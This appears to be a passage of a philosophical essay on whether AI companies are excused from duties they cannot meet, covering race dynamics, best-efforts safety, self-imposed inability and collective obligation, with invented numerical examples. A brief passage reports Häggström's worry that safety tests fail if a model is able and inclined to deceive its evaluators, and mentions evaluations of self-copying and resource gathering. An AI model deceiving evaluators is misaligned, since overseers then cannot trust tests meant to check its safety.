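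Another of Williams's cases fits the company better. Jim, a traveler in South America, comes upon a captain about to have twenty captives shot. The captain offers to release nineteen if Jim shoots one himself. Williams thinks Jim probably should accept, though he denies that this is obvious. The captives are begging Jim to do it, and the one he shoots would have died anyway. If a careful AI company made everyone safer by building, the people at risk would likewise have reason to want it to build, and it would matter less that nobody had asked them.

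So a great deal depends on whether line 2 is true. It treats rivals' decisions as fixed, although rivals could decide otherwise. Williams remarks that if the captain told Jim "you leave me with no alternative", he would be lying. Each AI company can cast itself as Jim and its competitors as the captain. Häggström recalls that the founders of OpenAI acted partly out of distrust of DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI out of distrust of OpenAI. Each company presented itself as a safer developer, and each gave the others one more competitor to worry about. Häggström accepts that "someone else will" helps explain what the companies do, but he stresses that an explanation isn't automatically an excuse.

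Williams considered whether George's example might influence other people, but dismissed the idea because George has no public role and other chemists have probably made up their minds already. By contrast, rivals, investors and several governments follow what a leading AI developer does, and a new release may lead a competitor to bring forward its own.

Restraint can also influence others. Bostrom describes a developer that uses some of its lead over competitors to take extra precautions. If the reasons for caution are clear enough, a competitor that catches up might be persuaded to halt as well. But he notes that present leads are only a few months, and warns that a pause may simply shift the work to less scrupulous developers. Anthropic has similarly claimed that pausing alone could make the world less safe. Whether a company does more good by building or refusing therefore depends on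 how others would respond.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a careful developer is deciding whether to join a race that its rivals have already begun. All the figures here are made up.

| What happens | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Only the rivals build | 6% |
| The careful developer joins, and the race continues at the same pace | 5% |
| The careful developer joins, and the race speeds up | 8% |

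The developer's staff will naturally look at the first two rows. Their safety work would cut the risk by a percentage point, which for eight billion people means 80 million fewer expected deaths. But they also have to estimate q, the probability that joining speeds up the race. If they join, the overall risk in percent is

5(1 − q) + 8q = 5 + 3q

and this is below 6 only if q is less than one third. If q is 20 percent, joining lowers the risk to 5.6 percent. If q is 50 percent, joining raises it to 6.5 percent, which means 40 million more expected deaths than if the developer had stayed out.

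Two people who agree on every figure in the table could still disagree about whether to join because they estimate q differently. Better safety work would change the threshold, but the decision would still depend on q. If the developer could cut the risk by two percentage points, making the last two rows 4 and 7 percent, joining would still make things worse if q were above two thirds.

Suppose, in the original table, that refusing to join has a 10 percent chance of leading the rivals to stop too, which would leave a risk of only 1 percent. The risk from staying out is then 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5 percent, and joining is better only if q is below one sixth. So even a modest chance of influencing the rivals can halve the risk of acceleration that the developer can accept.

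A company knows its own precautions fairly well, but it can only guess how its rivals will react. It also stands to make a lot of money if q is low. Outsiders therefore have good reason to distrust its estimate of q, even if they think highly of its engineers.

Even when the numbers support joining, the developer's justification holds only while its rivals keep building. If they stopped, the developer could no longer argue that someone worse would build the system, and it would have to stop too or find another justification.

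### "We are doing the best we can"

Another common thought is that if nobody can give full assurance, developers owe us only their best efforts to make the system safe. On this view, a company that tests its models thoroughly and uses the best known safeguards has done its duty and may build.

Nobody can do more than their best, but this argument considers only the best way of building. Suppose we rank the options like this:

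1. Build with assurance.
2. Do not build.
3. Build with best efforts at safety.
4. Build carelessly.

If the top option is impossible, the best remaining option is not to build. Building with best efforts is the best remaining option only if the developer can't refrain, just as a driver whose brakes fail halfway down a mountain can't stop, or if refraining would lead to something worse. A developer that says refraining would make things worse is relying on the lives lost to delay or on its rivals' behavior, so its best efforts don't separately justify building.

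Partial safety measures can even do harm. Economists describe the general problem in the theory of second best: when one condition of the ideal outcome can't hold, coming as close as possible on the others may make things worse. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks you for chalk to improve her grip. Chalk is a safety device, but here it will only help her climb higher before she falls, so it would be kinder to refuse. Similarly, a safeguard that prevents small failures in AI might allow developers to keep going until a much more powerful system fails.

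The argument works only if a serious failure is certain to happen at some point. Cappelen and colleagues argue that it is, because safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, and near-perfect safety is much harder to achieve than destruction. An optimist can reply that safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Others might say that a safeguard is worth having if it also softens the fall. These replies seem strong enough to reject the conclusion that safety work in general does more harm than good. But the story shows why one can't assume that adding safeguards to a dangerous project is the next best thing to making it safe. The climber, unlike a bystander who can only offer or withhold chalk, can come down while she is still near the ground.

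Great effort may also leave the important question unanswered. Before the first nuclear explosion in 1945, some physicists worried that it might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Häggström describes how three of them investigated. In a report dated 1946, they found ignition very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable". The test had already gone ahead. We now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but the people in charge didn't know that at the time. Häggström sees the same pattern in OpenAI's report on GPT-4, where the company concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources, and said that more research was needed.

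Häggström thinks present safety tests have a deeper problem. Developers can rely on the results only if the model isn't both able and inclined to deceive them, which is one of the things they most need to find out. If he is right, a company could work extremely hard on these tests and still learn very little about whether its system is safe. It would deserve some credit for trying, and if it had already released the system, it would have successor duties to limit the damage. But its effort would not make a further release safe.

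### Where impossibility still matters

These arguments weigh reasons for building against reasons for refraining, and none of them relies on "ought implies can". Suppose researchers found a way to give the required assurance, but it took twenty years. The requirement could then be met, so the first premise of the argument for lapse would be false. But the reasons for building would remain, because people would still die during the wait and rivals might still build first.

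In Bostrom's model, the impossibility of progress can favor building. If research could never make AI any safer, r would be zero and his launch threshold would rise back to 97 percent, because waiting would lead to deaths and gain nothing. This makes delay less worthwhile, but the duty to refrain still counts against building.

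## Does an inability you brought on yourself cancel the obligation?

According to Russell, AI companies cannot give the assurance he asks for because they chose a technology that nobody understands well enough. If he is right, their inability is self-imposed, meaning that their own earlier choices caused it. People are usually slower to accept "I can't" from someone who could have avoided that position.

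In Vranas's dialogue, a student goes to the movies instead of writing her essay. Three minutes before the deadline, she argues that she has no obligation to hand it in because she can't. The professor objects that people could then "get rid of unwanted obligations" by making themselves unable to fulfill them. She replies that it would be absurdly demanding to still require her to hand in an essay that doesn't exist.

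Walter Sinnott-Armstrong used a similar story against "ought implies can" in *'Ought' Conversationally Implies 'Can'* (1984). At noon, Adams promises to meet Brown at six. At five he goes to a movie instead, in a theater 65 minutes from the meeting place. From then on he can't keep his promise. If "ought implies can" is true, it seems he no longer has to keep it once he sits down to watch the movie.

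### Three verdicts on Adams

It helps to compare this Adams with an unlucky one, who sets out in good time but whose car breaks down. At half past five, neither can reach Brown by six. Philosophers have three main views about what the two men's duties are at that moment:

| View | Adams at the movies | Adams with the broken-down car |
|---|---|---|
| The duty persists | He still has a duty to be there at six. | He still has a duty to be there at six. |
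| The duty expires | He no longer has that duty, but he did wrong by going to the movies. | He no longer has that duty, and he did nothing wrong. |
| Only innocent inability cancels a duty | He still has a duty to be there at six. | He no longer has that duty. |

The first view rejects ought implies can, the second accepts it, and the third restricts it to agents who are not at fault.

### Does the duty outlast the ability?

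The philosopher Michael Stocker thinks it would be a bad joke for someone who has squandered his money to say that he no longer ought to repay his debts. Sinnott-Armstrong appeals to what people say. If Adams called from the theater at six, Brown might well tell him he ought to be there, even though Brown knows Adams can't be. If Brown's remark is literally true, Adams still has the duty.

Vranas doubts that such remarks show the obligation survives. In the wedding story, the man has flown to Seattle. He calls the woman in Boston at 8:57, and she says he ought to be there by nine. But she might say much the same at 9:01, when nobody thinks he still has a duty to arrive by nine. If he asked her what he should do now, she would tell him to come back as soon as he can. It would be very odd to tell him to come back by nine. Vranas therefore thinks she is blaming him, or saying how things should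 have been.

In *“The Thing to Do” Implies “Can”*, Southwood distinguishes two questions, which helps to explain why both sides can sound right. He thinks we settle "What ought I to do?" by forming a belief and "What am I to do?" by making a decision. For example, you can be sure that you ought not to eat a sixth pain au chocolat and still be undecided about whether to eat it. It makes sense to ask yourself whether to do something only if you can do it, which is why nobody asks whether to kiss their wife yesterday. So "the thing to do" does imply "can".

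Southwood's example is a man who borrows a prized first edition of Newton's *Principia* and burns it instead of giving it back. Returning the book can no longer be the thing for him to do. But it may still be true that he ought to return it, unless what we ought to do is always the thing to do, which Southwood leaves open. Similarly, the student wants to know what to do at 8:57, and the professor's answer about her obligation may be true but doesn't help her decide.

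Those who think the duty persists also have to explain when it ends. Vranas asks why the student would still have a duty at 8:59 to hand in the essay by nine, but not at 9:01. A simple answer is that she breaches the duty at nine, and after that there is nothing left of it to fulfill, only a failure to make up for. The persistence view therefore doesn't depend on the far-fetched possibility that she could still finish at 8:59 by typing at superhuman speed.

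### Can Adams be at fault if he no longer has the duty?

Vranas thinks Adams's duty to meet Brown expires at five. Until then Adams has that duty, so he also has a duty not to do anything that would make him miss the appointment. He breaches this second duty by going to the movies. After that he has successor duties, such as calling Brown and apologizing.

Michael Zimmerman holds a similar view. His version of the principle, quoted by Kühler (2015) in *Demanding the Impossible*, gives separate times for the obligation and the act: if you ought now to do something later, then you can now do it later. Suppose you have promised to drive a friend to the airport this afternoon, and your car is at the garage until noon. You can't drive anyone this morning, but it is true this morning that you can drive your friend this afternoon. Likewise, until Adams goes into the theater, he can still meet Brown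 at six.

Critics object that this blames Adams for the wrong thing, because Brown will complain that Adams failed to turn up, not that he saw a movie. Vranas replies that we naturally blame people for the bad consequences of their wrong acts. He adds that the earlier act can be wrong even if the later failure never happens. If the woman in Boston calls off the wedding just after the man's plane leaves, he hasn't missed a wedding, but he was still wrong to get on the plane.

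The professor's worry about shedding duties is also weaker than it seems. Vranas points out that even people who reject ought implies can must admit that you can sometimes end a duty by doing something wrong. If the student killed the professor, she would have nobody to give the essay to, but she would still be to blame. So the principle is objectionable only if it lets people escape their duties without being blameworthy or owing anything afterward. On Vranas's account it doesn't, since the student is still blameworthy and still deserves to fail the course.

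Bassford presses the case against expiry with a variant of the Adams story. Applied to Adams, there are three objections:

1. Suppose Brown calls at 5:30 to warn that he'll hold a grudge if Adams misses yet another dinner. Adams could truthfully reply that he has no obligation to be there.
2. Suppose that Brown calls at 5:30 to cancel. Adams seems to have had a lucky escape, but if his duty has already expired, there was no duty to escape from.
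3. Adams can't have broken a promise to be there at six when it is only 5:30. If the duty has expired by then, he can't break it at six either, so he never breaks it at all.

Vranas has a good answer to the second objection, that Adams escapes the bad consequences of what he did. On the first objection, Adams's reply would be true but irrelevant, because Brown can resent Adams's decision to go to the movies. The third objection is harder to answer. Vranas distinguishes duties that expire because someone has violated them from duties that expire unfulfilled, and he has to put Adams's duty to be there at six in the second group. Yet anyone would say that Adams broke his promise. Someone who thinks the duty expires can reply that Adams broke the promise by making it impossible to keep. That seems acceptable, but it is not how we usually describe broken promises.

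Vranas's rare-book argument, in which you have lost a friend's copy and can buy the only other one, also applies to self-imposed inability. Suppose you deliberately burned the book, like Southwood's borrower. You clearly still ought to buy the second copy and give it to your friend by nine. But few people would say that you must give her both copies. If you don't have to, you no longer have a duty to return the first copy, even though you are entirely to blame for its loss.

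This tells us less about Adams, since nothing he can do by six would be nearly as good for Brown as being there. Vranas acknowledges that the argument covers only cases in which a suitable replacement duty arises before the deadline, so someone could accept it and still think that Adams's duty lasts until six.

### Going back to when Adams was still able

Vranas and Zimmerman defend a synchronic principle, on which duty and ability have to coincide. Bassford defends a diachronic one, called "ought implies can or could have", which allows them to come apart. With t₀ for the moment when the duty first arose, the two principles are:

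- Synchronic: if you have a duty at t, you are able at t to fulfill it.
- Diachronic: if you have a duty at t, you are able at t to fulfill it, or you were able at t₀.

Adams could keep his promise when he made it at noon, so Bassford can say that Adams still has the duty at 5:30. The diachronic principle therefore supports the conclusion many people want while keeping the link between duty and ability. It also implies that the unlucky Adams still has the duty, although Bassford would probably not blame him.

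However, *The Culpable Inability Problem for Synchronic and Diachronic ‘Ought Implies Can’* (King, 2019) argues that self-imposed inability is a problem for both kinds of principle. In one of King's examples, which Bassford discusses, Margo wants a five-dollar iced latte but doesn't want to pay for it. She deliberately leaves her wallet at home, knowing that the café will make the drink before asking for the money. When the cashier asks her to pay, she can't. She also couldn't pay when the duty arose, because her wallet was already at home. So even the diachronic principle seems to imply that she has no duty to pay.

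One could go back further, to when Margo still had her wallet. Howard-Snyder has defended a version on which an ability at some other time can be enough. Bassford objects that this would also place obligations on innocent people. Suppose an army medic is able to treat a wounded soldier at 12:45, becomes catatonic with fear at 12:50, and is ordered to treat her at 1:00. He is unable to carry out the order at any time after he receives it, and it would be harsh to say that he has a duty to do so because he could have treated her fifteen minutes earlier. But if we go back far enough to hold Margo to her obligation, we have to hold the medic to his as well. She planned her inability and he didn't, and no choice of times will capture that difference.

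Bassford answers that Margo has a duty to pay, but only a pro tanto one. Failing in such a duty can still be serious. If you promised a sick friend a kidney but give it to your father instead, you may be doing the right thing overall, yet you wrong your friend far more than if you had broken a promise to give him chewing gum. That is true, but your father's need outweighs your promise, whereas nothing seems to outweigh Margo's duty to pay for her coffee.

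A better answer is that Margo did wrong by ordering a drink she had made sure she couldn't pay for, just as Gaius's mule driver was at fault for taking the reins. She also owes the café five dollars now, and she can go home and get the money. We can say both whether or not she has a duty to pay on the spot.

The same argument applies to the student. Kühler thinks that saying she can "now" hand in the essay tomorrow only causes confusion, because by that reasoning a three-year-old who will one day drive can "now" drive later. She could, however, write the essay the evening before. Kühler therefore proposes that she had either two duties, one to write the essay and one to hand it in, or a single duty to do both.

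Suppose the student has two duties, one to write the essay and one to hand it in. Suppose also that she has to write it only because she has to hand it in, and that she has to hand it in only if she will be able to at nine. If she doesn't write it, she won't be able to hand it in, so she has no duty to hand it in and never had a duty to write it. She could then escape both duties by doing nothing. A single duty to write the essay and hand it in avoids this result, because the evening before, she can still do both.

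### Excusing only the innocent

The third view is that inability cancels a duty only if the inability isn't the agent's fault. Henne and colleagues don't propose this as a repair, since they think restricting the principle amounts to giving it up, but they provide some support for it. In their example, Brit has promised to meet Dan for a beer and has a car accident on the way. Most people would stop saying that Brit ought to meet Dan. Henne and colleagues suggest this is because Brit isn't to blame, not simply because Brit can't get there. In the experiments described earlier, participants tended to say that Adams still ought to come if he had stayed at home on purpose.

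Kühler's own account of the principle suggests a reason for treating the two cases differently. He thinks the principle answers a moral question, whether it would be fair or sensible to demand something of a person who can't do it, and isn't true by definition. It seems unfair to demand that the unlucky Adams reach Brown by six. The other Adams has much less reason to complain, since he could have met the demand by skipping the movie.

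Still, the two men can do exactly the same things at 5:30, and both should call Brown. It's hard to see what more the guilty one must do if he also has a duty to be there at six. Saying he has that duty might just be a way of recording that he was at fault, and a crude one, since fault comes in degrees. A third Adams might leave at 5:25 for the half-hour drive and get stuck in ordinary traffic, and we would have to decide whether his small mistake keeps the whole duty in force.

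The restricted principle also relies on an earlier duty. Going to the movies at five is not normally a fault, but it was for Adams because he had promised to be somewhere else at six, and so had a duty to keep himself able to get there. We have to recognize that duty before we can decide whose inability is innocent, and the expiry view uses the same duty to explain what Adams did wrong.

### Is your own bad behavior a fact you can plan around?

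People sometimes try to avoid a duty by saying that they won't do it, rather than that they can't. Professor Procrastinate, whom we met as a book reviewer, is the standard example. Holly Smith introduced the case in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter took it up in 1986. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a graduate student asks the professor to comment on a paper that she is going to present at a job interview. Suppose we score the outcomes like this:

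- The professor accepts and writes the comments, and the student gets a first-rate job: 10.
- The professor declines, someone else writes mediocre comments, and she gets a second-rate job: 5.
- The professor accepts but never writes the comments, and she gets no job: 0.

The professor is able to write the comments, but if he accepted, he would freely choose not to write them. Actualists say he ought to do whatever would in fact turn out best. Accepting would result in 0, so on their view he ought to decline. Possibilists say he ought to do whatever is part of the best course of action open to him. Accepting is part of the course that leads to 10, so on their view he ought to accept.

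A drawback of possibilism is that it requires him to accept even though he won't write the comments, which leads to the worst outcome, however terrible we make that outcome. Possibilists reply by distinguishing two duties. He ought to accept and write the comments, but given that he won't write them, he ought to decline.

A friend who knows him well should also advise him to decline, which looks like evidence for actualism. The philosopher Fred Feldman answers that the best advice isn't always true. If a contrary child always does the opposite of what you say, and hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, you should not tell him to turn right.

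The main objection to actualism is that it excuses people from obligations because they have a bad character. A more conscientious professor would have a duty to accept, and this one escapes it only because he would behave badly later. Timmerman and Swenson (2019), in *How to Be an Actualist and Blame People*, make the objection more vivid with the case of Gabi, who has 500 dollars. If she still has the money tomorrow, she could use it to save three lives or to buy herself a tablet, and she knows she would wrongly buy the tablet. So she buys the tablet today to avoid doing wrong tomorrow.

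By spending the money, Gabi turns her unwillingness to save anyone into an inability. According to actualism, spending it was permissible, since she wouldn't have helped anybody if she had kept it. Actualism has a worse implication in the case of Tammy, who tortures a cat for five minutes because she knows that otherwise she would choose to torture it for ten minutes later. It implies that she ought to do this, although she could leave the cat alone.

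Many actualists now hold that people may treat their future choices as fixed only if they can't currently control them. If the professor could ensure that he writes the comments by firmly deciding today to write them, his bad habits don't excuse him. But if no decision he made today would last, he has to plan around his future behavior as he would around somebody else's.

This is an improvement, but it doesn't help with Gabi's case. Timmerman and Swenson stipulate that nothing she resolves today would make her give the money tomorrow, even though tomorrow she would only need to decide to give it. They are trying to defend actualism, but they agree that she seems just as blameworthy for buying the tablet today as she would be for buying it tomorrow, and they look for a way to develop the theory to allow for this.

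Jackson and Pargetter's own version is less lenient. They say that the professor ought to decline when we compare only accepting and declining, but that he also ought to accept and write the comments when we compare everything he could do over the whole period. He can't do both, but he can avoid breaching any duty by accepting and writing the comments, because accepting would then not lead to disaster. Their view requires them to deny that if he ought to accept and write, he ought to accept.

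Someone may also doubt that there is yet a fact about what the professor would freely do. The article *Probabilism* develops an alternative to both theories for people who think free choice requires an open future. If the future is open, there is at most a chance that he would write the comments. With the scores above, accepting has the higher expected value only if that chance is more than one half, and a professor who knows his own record may well think it is lower.

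Planning around your own bad behavior is sometimes sensible. A man who knows that he drives home after drinking should leave his car keys with a friend. He takes this precaution because he expects to do wrong, and he doesn't claim that expecting it makes drunk driving any less wrong. The professor may be right to decline for the same reason. But he could have helped the student properly, and he can still be criticized for being unwilling to. Smith's later view accounts for this with two levels of duty. By declining, the professor fulfills his secondary duty, which is better than breaching both, but he still breaches his primary one.

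The man with the car keys protects other people from his future choice. Gabi's purchase is not a precaution in this sense, because the three people die either way and she protects only her own moral record.

### When a party makes its own contract impossible to keep

Contract lawyers have had to deal with self-imposed inability because somebody has to bear the loss. Roman law did not release a debtor whose own fault made performance impossible, despite the maxim in Justinian's Digest that there is no obligation to do the impossible. Elsewhere in the Digest, the jurist Paul discusses an older rule that a debtor's fault "perpetuates" the obligation. Someone who promised to hand over a slave and then killed him remained liable for a promise he could no longer keep.

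Modern American law has a similar limit. Under section 261 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a duty to perform ends when an event makes performance impracticable "without his fault", if the contract assumed that no such event would happen. An owner who has rented out a concert hall for Saturday is freed from the duty to provide it if lightning burns the hall down on Friday, but not if he set the fire himself. This is close to Adams's third view. But the section makes an exception where the contract or the circumstances indicate otherwise, so a party can take on the risk of events that are nobody's fault.

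An outside event and a party's own choice can together make performance impossible. In *Maritime National Fish v Ocean Trawlers* (1935), a Nova Scotia fishing company had hired a trawler, the *St. Cuthbert*, fitted with an otter trawl, a type of net that Canadian law forbade using without a license. The company operated five such trawlers and applied for five licenses, but the minister granted only three and let the company choose which boats would get them. The company chose three other boats, then argued that it no longer had to pay for the *St. Cuthbert* because fishing with it had become illegal.

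The Privy Council in London, then Canada's final court of appeal, ruled that the company still had to pay. A contract can end if its purpose is lost, which English lawyers call frustration, but here the frustration was self-induced. The company had not chosen the limit of three licenses and couldn't have obtained a license for every boat, but it could have obtained one for the *St. Cuthbert*.

These rules don't settle whether a duty persists or expires. A court that holds an owner liable for burning down his concert hall orders him to pay damages, not to provide the hall on Saturday. One lawyer could call this enforcing the original duty by other means and another could call it a successor duty, but the owner would pay the same amount either way. The choice of description matters less in law than whether the owner was at fault.

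### The duty to stay able

Suppose it is twenty to five, and Adams is standing outside the theater wondering whether to go in. He can still meet Brown at six. If duties persist when someone becomes unable to fulfill them, going in will lead him to breach his duty at six. If they expire, he still has the duty now, and going in would be wrong because it ensures that he won't fulfill it. If only innocent inability cancels a duty, going in won't cancel his. So on all three views he should stay out, and if he goes in anyway, Brown may blame him and expect an apology.

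Actualism is the only theory discussed here that might permit him to go in, and only if he would miss the appointment whatever he did now. Even its defenders are uncomfortable with what it implies about Gabi.

The duty to stay able to meet an obligation has limits. Adams didn't have to spend the afternoon next to the restaurant in case his car broke down, and before he made the promise he was free to see any movie he liked. But Margo's case suggests that this duty can begin before the obligation itself does, if you see the obligation coming and make yourself unable to meet it in order to escape it.

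This earlier duty matters more when a failure is harder to make up for afterward. Adams can apologize and buy the next dinner, and the fishing company could pay for the boat. But if an AI company dismisses the only engineers who know how to shut down one of its systems, or makes commitments that really do leave it unable to stop, and the system then causes a catastrophe, the company could do little to fulfill its successor duties. Its earlier duty not to disable itself would therefore matter far more.

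## Can a group be obliged to do what no member can do alone?

No single AI company can end the race to build more powerful AI, because if one stops, its rivals can carry on. The race would end if they all stopped, so the companies together seem able to do something that none of them can do alone. If ought implies can, no company has a duty to end the race by itself. It is harder to say whether the companies have that duty together, since it isn't obvious that a group of companies can have duties.

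Philosophers usually discuss this problem using rescue cases. In *The Possibility of Collective Moral Obligations*, Anne Schwenkenbecher describes a real accident in which a motorcyclist was trapped under a burning car. None of the passers-by could lift the car alone, but together they lifted it and saved his life. If they had all stood and watched instead, each could have truthfully said, "I couldn't have lifted it alone." Most people would still think the passers-by had failed in a duty.

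A developer can refrain from building even if its rivals build, so the duty to refrain doesn't raise this problem. The problem arises with a duty to ensure that nobody builds, which no developer can fulfill alone.

### What "can" means for different groups

In *How Much Can We Ask of Collective Agents?*, Collins treats a group that can make decisions, such as a company or a state, as an agent because its members are committed to following a shared decision procedure, which may include votes, committees, orders and informal talk. The group can do whatever this procedure could lead it to do. For example, friends who form a basketball team can't have a duty, as a team, to knit blankets tomorrow, because the team exists to play basketball and needs time to change its purpose. Given more time, they could talk it over and become a knitting circle.

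Collins thinks permanent limits of this kind are very rare. ExxonMobil's ventures into biofuels, wind and solar power, for example, suggest that its basic purpose is to supply energy. If so, it could eventually give up oil and move entirely into sustainable energy, so it can have a duty to start now. An AI company might likewise need years to become a different kind of business, but it could cancel a training run after one board meeting.

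Collins also denies that a company can complain, as a person can, that a duty demands too much of it. People may be entitled to protect the projects that give their lives meaning, as Williams thought George the chemist was. A company has its projects only because of a procedure that its founders imposed on it, so those projects have a weaker claim to protection. A company founded to build AI therefore can't object that stopping would mean giving up its central project. Any harm that stopping would do to employees or customers still matters, but for their sake.

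The AI industry has no shared decision procedure. No board can decide for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and their competitors, and no government can decide for both the United States and China. For groups like these, "can" has to mean joint ability, which is what several agents can bring about by combining what each can do. Schwenkenbecher says that two agents have the joint ability to do something if:

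1. Each has an action open to it, and the two actions together would produce the result.
2. The two actions are compatible.
3. Each agent can perform its action with a view to combining it with the other's.

The last condition excludes flukes. If a chip shortage happened to halt every company's training in the same week, this would not show that the companies could halt together on purpose. The condition also means that a group can lack joint ability because of ignorance. Schwenkenbecher argues that people during the Industrial Revolution were not jointly able to prevent global warming. They could have burned less coal, but they didn't know about the greenhouse effect, so they couldn't have done it as part of an effort to prevent warming.

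Humanity is in a worse position than the industry. If everyone who works in a chip factory or data center stayed at home for good, AI development would stop, but hardly any of them could do so as part of a joint plan. Schwenkenbecher does think that very large groups can have duties when each person's part is obvious and easy. Her example is vaccination, which protects a population against some diseases once about 90 percent of people have had it. It is hard to think of anything comparable that ordinary people could do about AI.

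### Who has the duty?

The philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith holds that only a single agent, such as a person or a company, can have an obligation. According to Blomberg and Petersson in *Team reasoning and collective moral obligation*, her reason is that to have an obligation you must be able to try to fulfill it, and only a single agent can try. They answer that several agents can try together if each tries to do its part.

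On Lawford-Smith's view, each passer-by at the accident may have a duty to help organize a rescue, but nobody has a duty to rescue the motorcyclist. Schwenkenbecher reports that Lawford-Smith accepts this consequence. It is uncomfortable because if ten people watched a man burn to death, we would accuse them of letting him die, and accusing each of them only of failing to beckon to the others would seem feeble. On this view, we could likewise criticize each AI company for not proposing talks, but we couldn't say that the companies had failed in a duty to stop the race.

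Schwenkenbecher thinks the passers-by hold the duty jointly, as two people play a duet, without there being a further agent, "the crowd", that holds it. She supports this with the case of three people and a heavy table that takes exactly two to lift, because a third would get in the way. It can't be that all three ought to lift it, and nothing singles out two of them. So the three together have a duty to get the table lifted, and they have to work out who does what.

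Felix Pinkert also bases joint duties on joint ability. Schwenkenbecher holds that this ability comes in degrees, and that agents have too little of it to be obliged when joint success is too unlikely. A joint duty can also disappear if the agents reasonably disagree about which option is best, or have too little time to find out. This could matter a great deal for AI, since the heads of some companies think a halt would be a mistake. But the disagreement has to be reasonable, and people can easily disagree with a plan because it would cost them billions of dollars.

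Bill Wringe goes further and argues that a group can have an obligation without being an agent. He thinks the world's population as a whole has a duty to secure everyone's basic subsistence, and that this gives individuals duties to organize. According to Blomberg and Petersson, he suggests that a group may be capable enough to have an obligation if it can do what is required fairly reliably, and not just by luck. Even by this standard, humanity doesn't seem able to prevent dangerous AI, since nothing makes eight billion people reliably act together. "Humanity ought not to build this" can still be true as a statement of how things should be, which is the sense Bradley allows for ideals, but it doesn't specify what any particular person should do.

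Blomberg and Petersson connect joint duties to a way of reasoning. In their main example, Agnetha and Benny reach a burning building from opposite sides and can't communicate. Two children are in one room and one is in another. The rescue succeeds only if both adults go to the same room. The table shows how many children they save.

| | Benny goes to the two children | Benny goes to the one child |
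|---|---|---|
| Agnetha goes to the two children | 2 | 0 |
| Agnetha goes to the one child | 0 | 1 |

Agnetha and Benny should clearly both go to the two children, but what each should do individually depends on where the other is going. If Agnetha treats Benny's two choices as equally likely, then on average she would save one child by going to the two children and half a child by going to the single child. But if she knows that Benny reasons in the same way, she can be confident that he will go to the two children, which contradicts the even odds she started from.

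The difficulty disappears if each of them asks "What should we do?", which economists call team reasoning. Blomberg and Petersson propose that several people have a duty together only if the action would have the morally best result, they have the joint ability to do it, and each of them can see the situation from the group's point of view and reason about what the group should do. People who can reason this way but stubbornly think only about themselves don't escape the duty.

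Blomberg and Petersson doubt that accounts of group obligation based on small emergencies apply to problems like climate change. The AI industry falls between these cases. Only a few companies build the most powerful systems, and their leaders know each other, so it shouldn't be hard for them to ask what they should do together. But they are competitors, and they don't agree on the answer as easily as people in a small emergency would.

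### How a group's duty reaches its members

Lawford-Smith (2012), in *The Feasibility of Collectives' Actions*, considers what an organized group's duty means for its members. The four men who make up a furniture removal company drop a piano and trap a child underneath. The company ought to lift the piano, but it is too heavy for any one of them, so a member called Kewa can't have a duty to lift it alone. Normally he ought to take a share of the weight that suits his strength. But that would be useless if the others had run away. What he ought to do depends on how the members' efforts combine:

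| Situation | What each member ought to do |
|---|---|
| Every push eases the child's suffering a little | Push, whatever the others do |
| All the members are needed | Take a share, unless it is reasonable to believe that somebody else won't |
| There are eight members and four are enough | Take a share, unless it is reasonable to believe that enough others will |
| There are eight members and more than four would get in the way | Take a share, unless it is reasonable to believe that so many others will that helping would do harm |

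An AI company's duty to stop depends on whether stopping alone would reduce the danger. If the danger remains the same until the last company stops, a company has an excuse when it has good reason to think that a rival will carry on. If each company that stops makes a catastrophe a little less likely, each ought to stop whatever its rivals do. The argument that someone else will build the system anyway works only if one company's stopping would not make a catastrophe less likely.

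The belief that others won't help also has to be reasonable. If the other three are already bending down to lift the piano, Kewa can't excuse himself by insisting that they won't. His share of the obligation also includes trying to persuade the others to help. Lawford-Smith considers a group whose members agree that nobody will help, which gives each member excellent evidence that the others won't. She accepts that each then does no wrong by not lifting, but says that each is to blame for the conspiracy. AI executives who keep telling each other that nobody will ever stop give each other the same excuse, even though they aren't conspiring.

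If the piano had fallen in front of four strangers, there would be no company to have the duty. Collins and Lawford-Smith think that in such cases each person ought to take steps toward forming a group that can act. Lawford-Smith points out that nobody can form a group alone, so the question of what the others will do comes up again. The best answer seems to be that a person can take some of the steps alone, such as saying "I'll lift if you will", which takes almost no effort. An AI company could likewise announce the terms on which it would stop, invite its rivals to talks, and support a regulator with the power to decide for all of them.

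### Three developers who can each stop

Suppose only three developers, A, B and C, can build a certain dangerous system. Each can stop whenever it likes, but the danger passes only if all three do. Each developer assigns these invented values to the outcomes: 10 if all three stop, 6 if it keeps building, and 0 if it stops while a rival builds. So each prefers to stop if both others stop, and to keep building otherwise.

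Let p be the chance that both of A's rivals stop. Stopping is worth 10p to A on average, so A does better by stopping only if

10p > 6

which means that p has to be above 60 percent. If the developers can't communicate, A might think each rival is as likely to stop as not, which makes p only 25 percent. A therefore carries on building, and B and C do the same for the same reason. They all end up with 6 when they could have had 10.

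Conditional promises look like the solution. Each developer says "I'll stop if you two stop." But all three can keep this promise by carrying on, because nobody has stopped yet. They also need a starting signal, such as an agreement that everyone stops on March 1 if all three have signed by then. After they sign, A still has to judge whether its rivals will keep their word:

| | Chance that each rival stops | Chance that both stop | Value to A of stopping | What A does |
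|---|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 50% | 25% | 2.5 | Builds |
| Promises without inspection | 70% | 49% | 4.9 | Builds |
| Promises with inspection | 90% | 81% | 8.1 | Stops |

Inspection also makes misplaced trust less costly. If A would discover within weeks that a rival was cheating, and could then start building again, stopping while a rival builds might be worth 4 instead of 0. A would then do better by stopping if

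10p + 4(1 − p) > 6

or whenever p is above one third. The promises in the second row, with their 49 percent, would then be enough.

An agreement to stop is harder to sustain if each developer most wants to build while the others stop. Suppose that outcome is worth 12 to a developer, and everyone stopping is worth 10. A developer then does better by cheating even if it is certain its rivals will stop, so the agreement needs a penalty as well as inspectors. A penalty of 5 would be enough if inspectors caught more than 40 percent of cheats, because the expected payoff from cheating would then be below 12 − 0.4 × 5 = 10.

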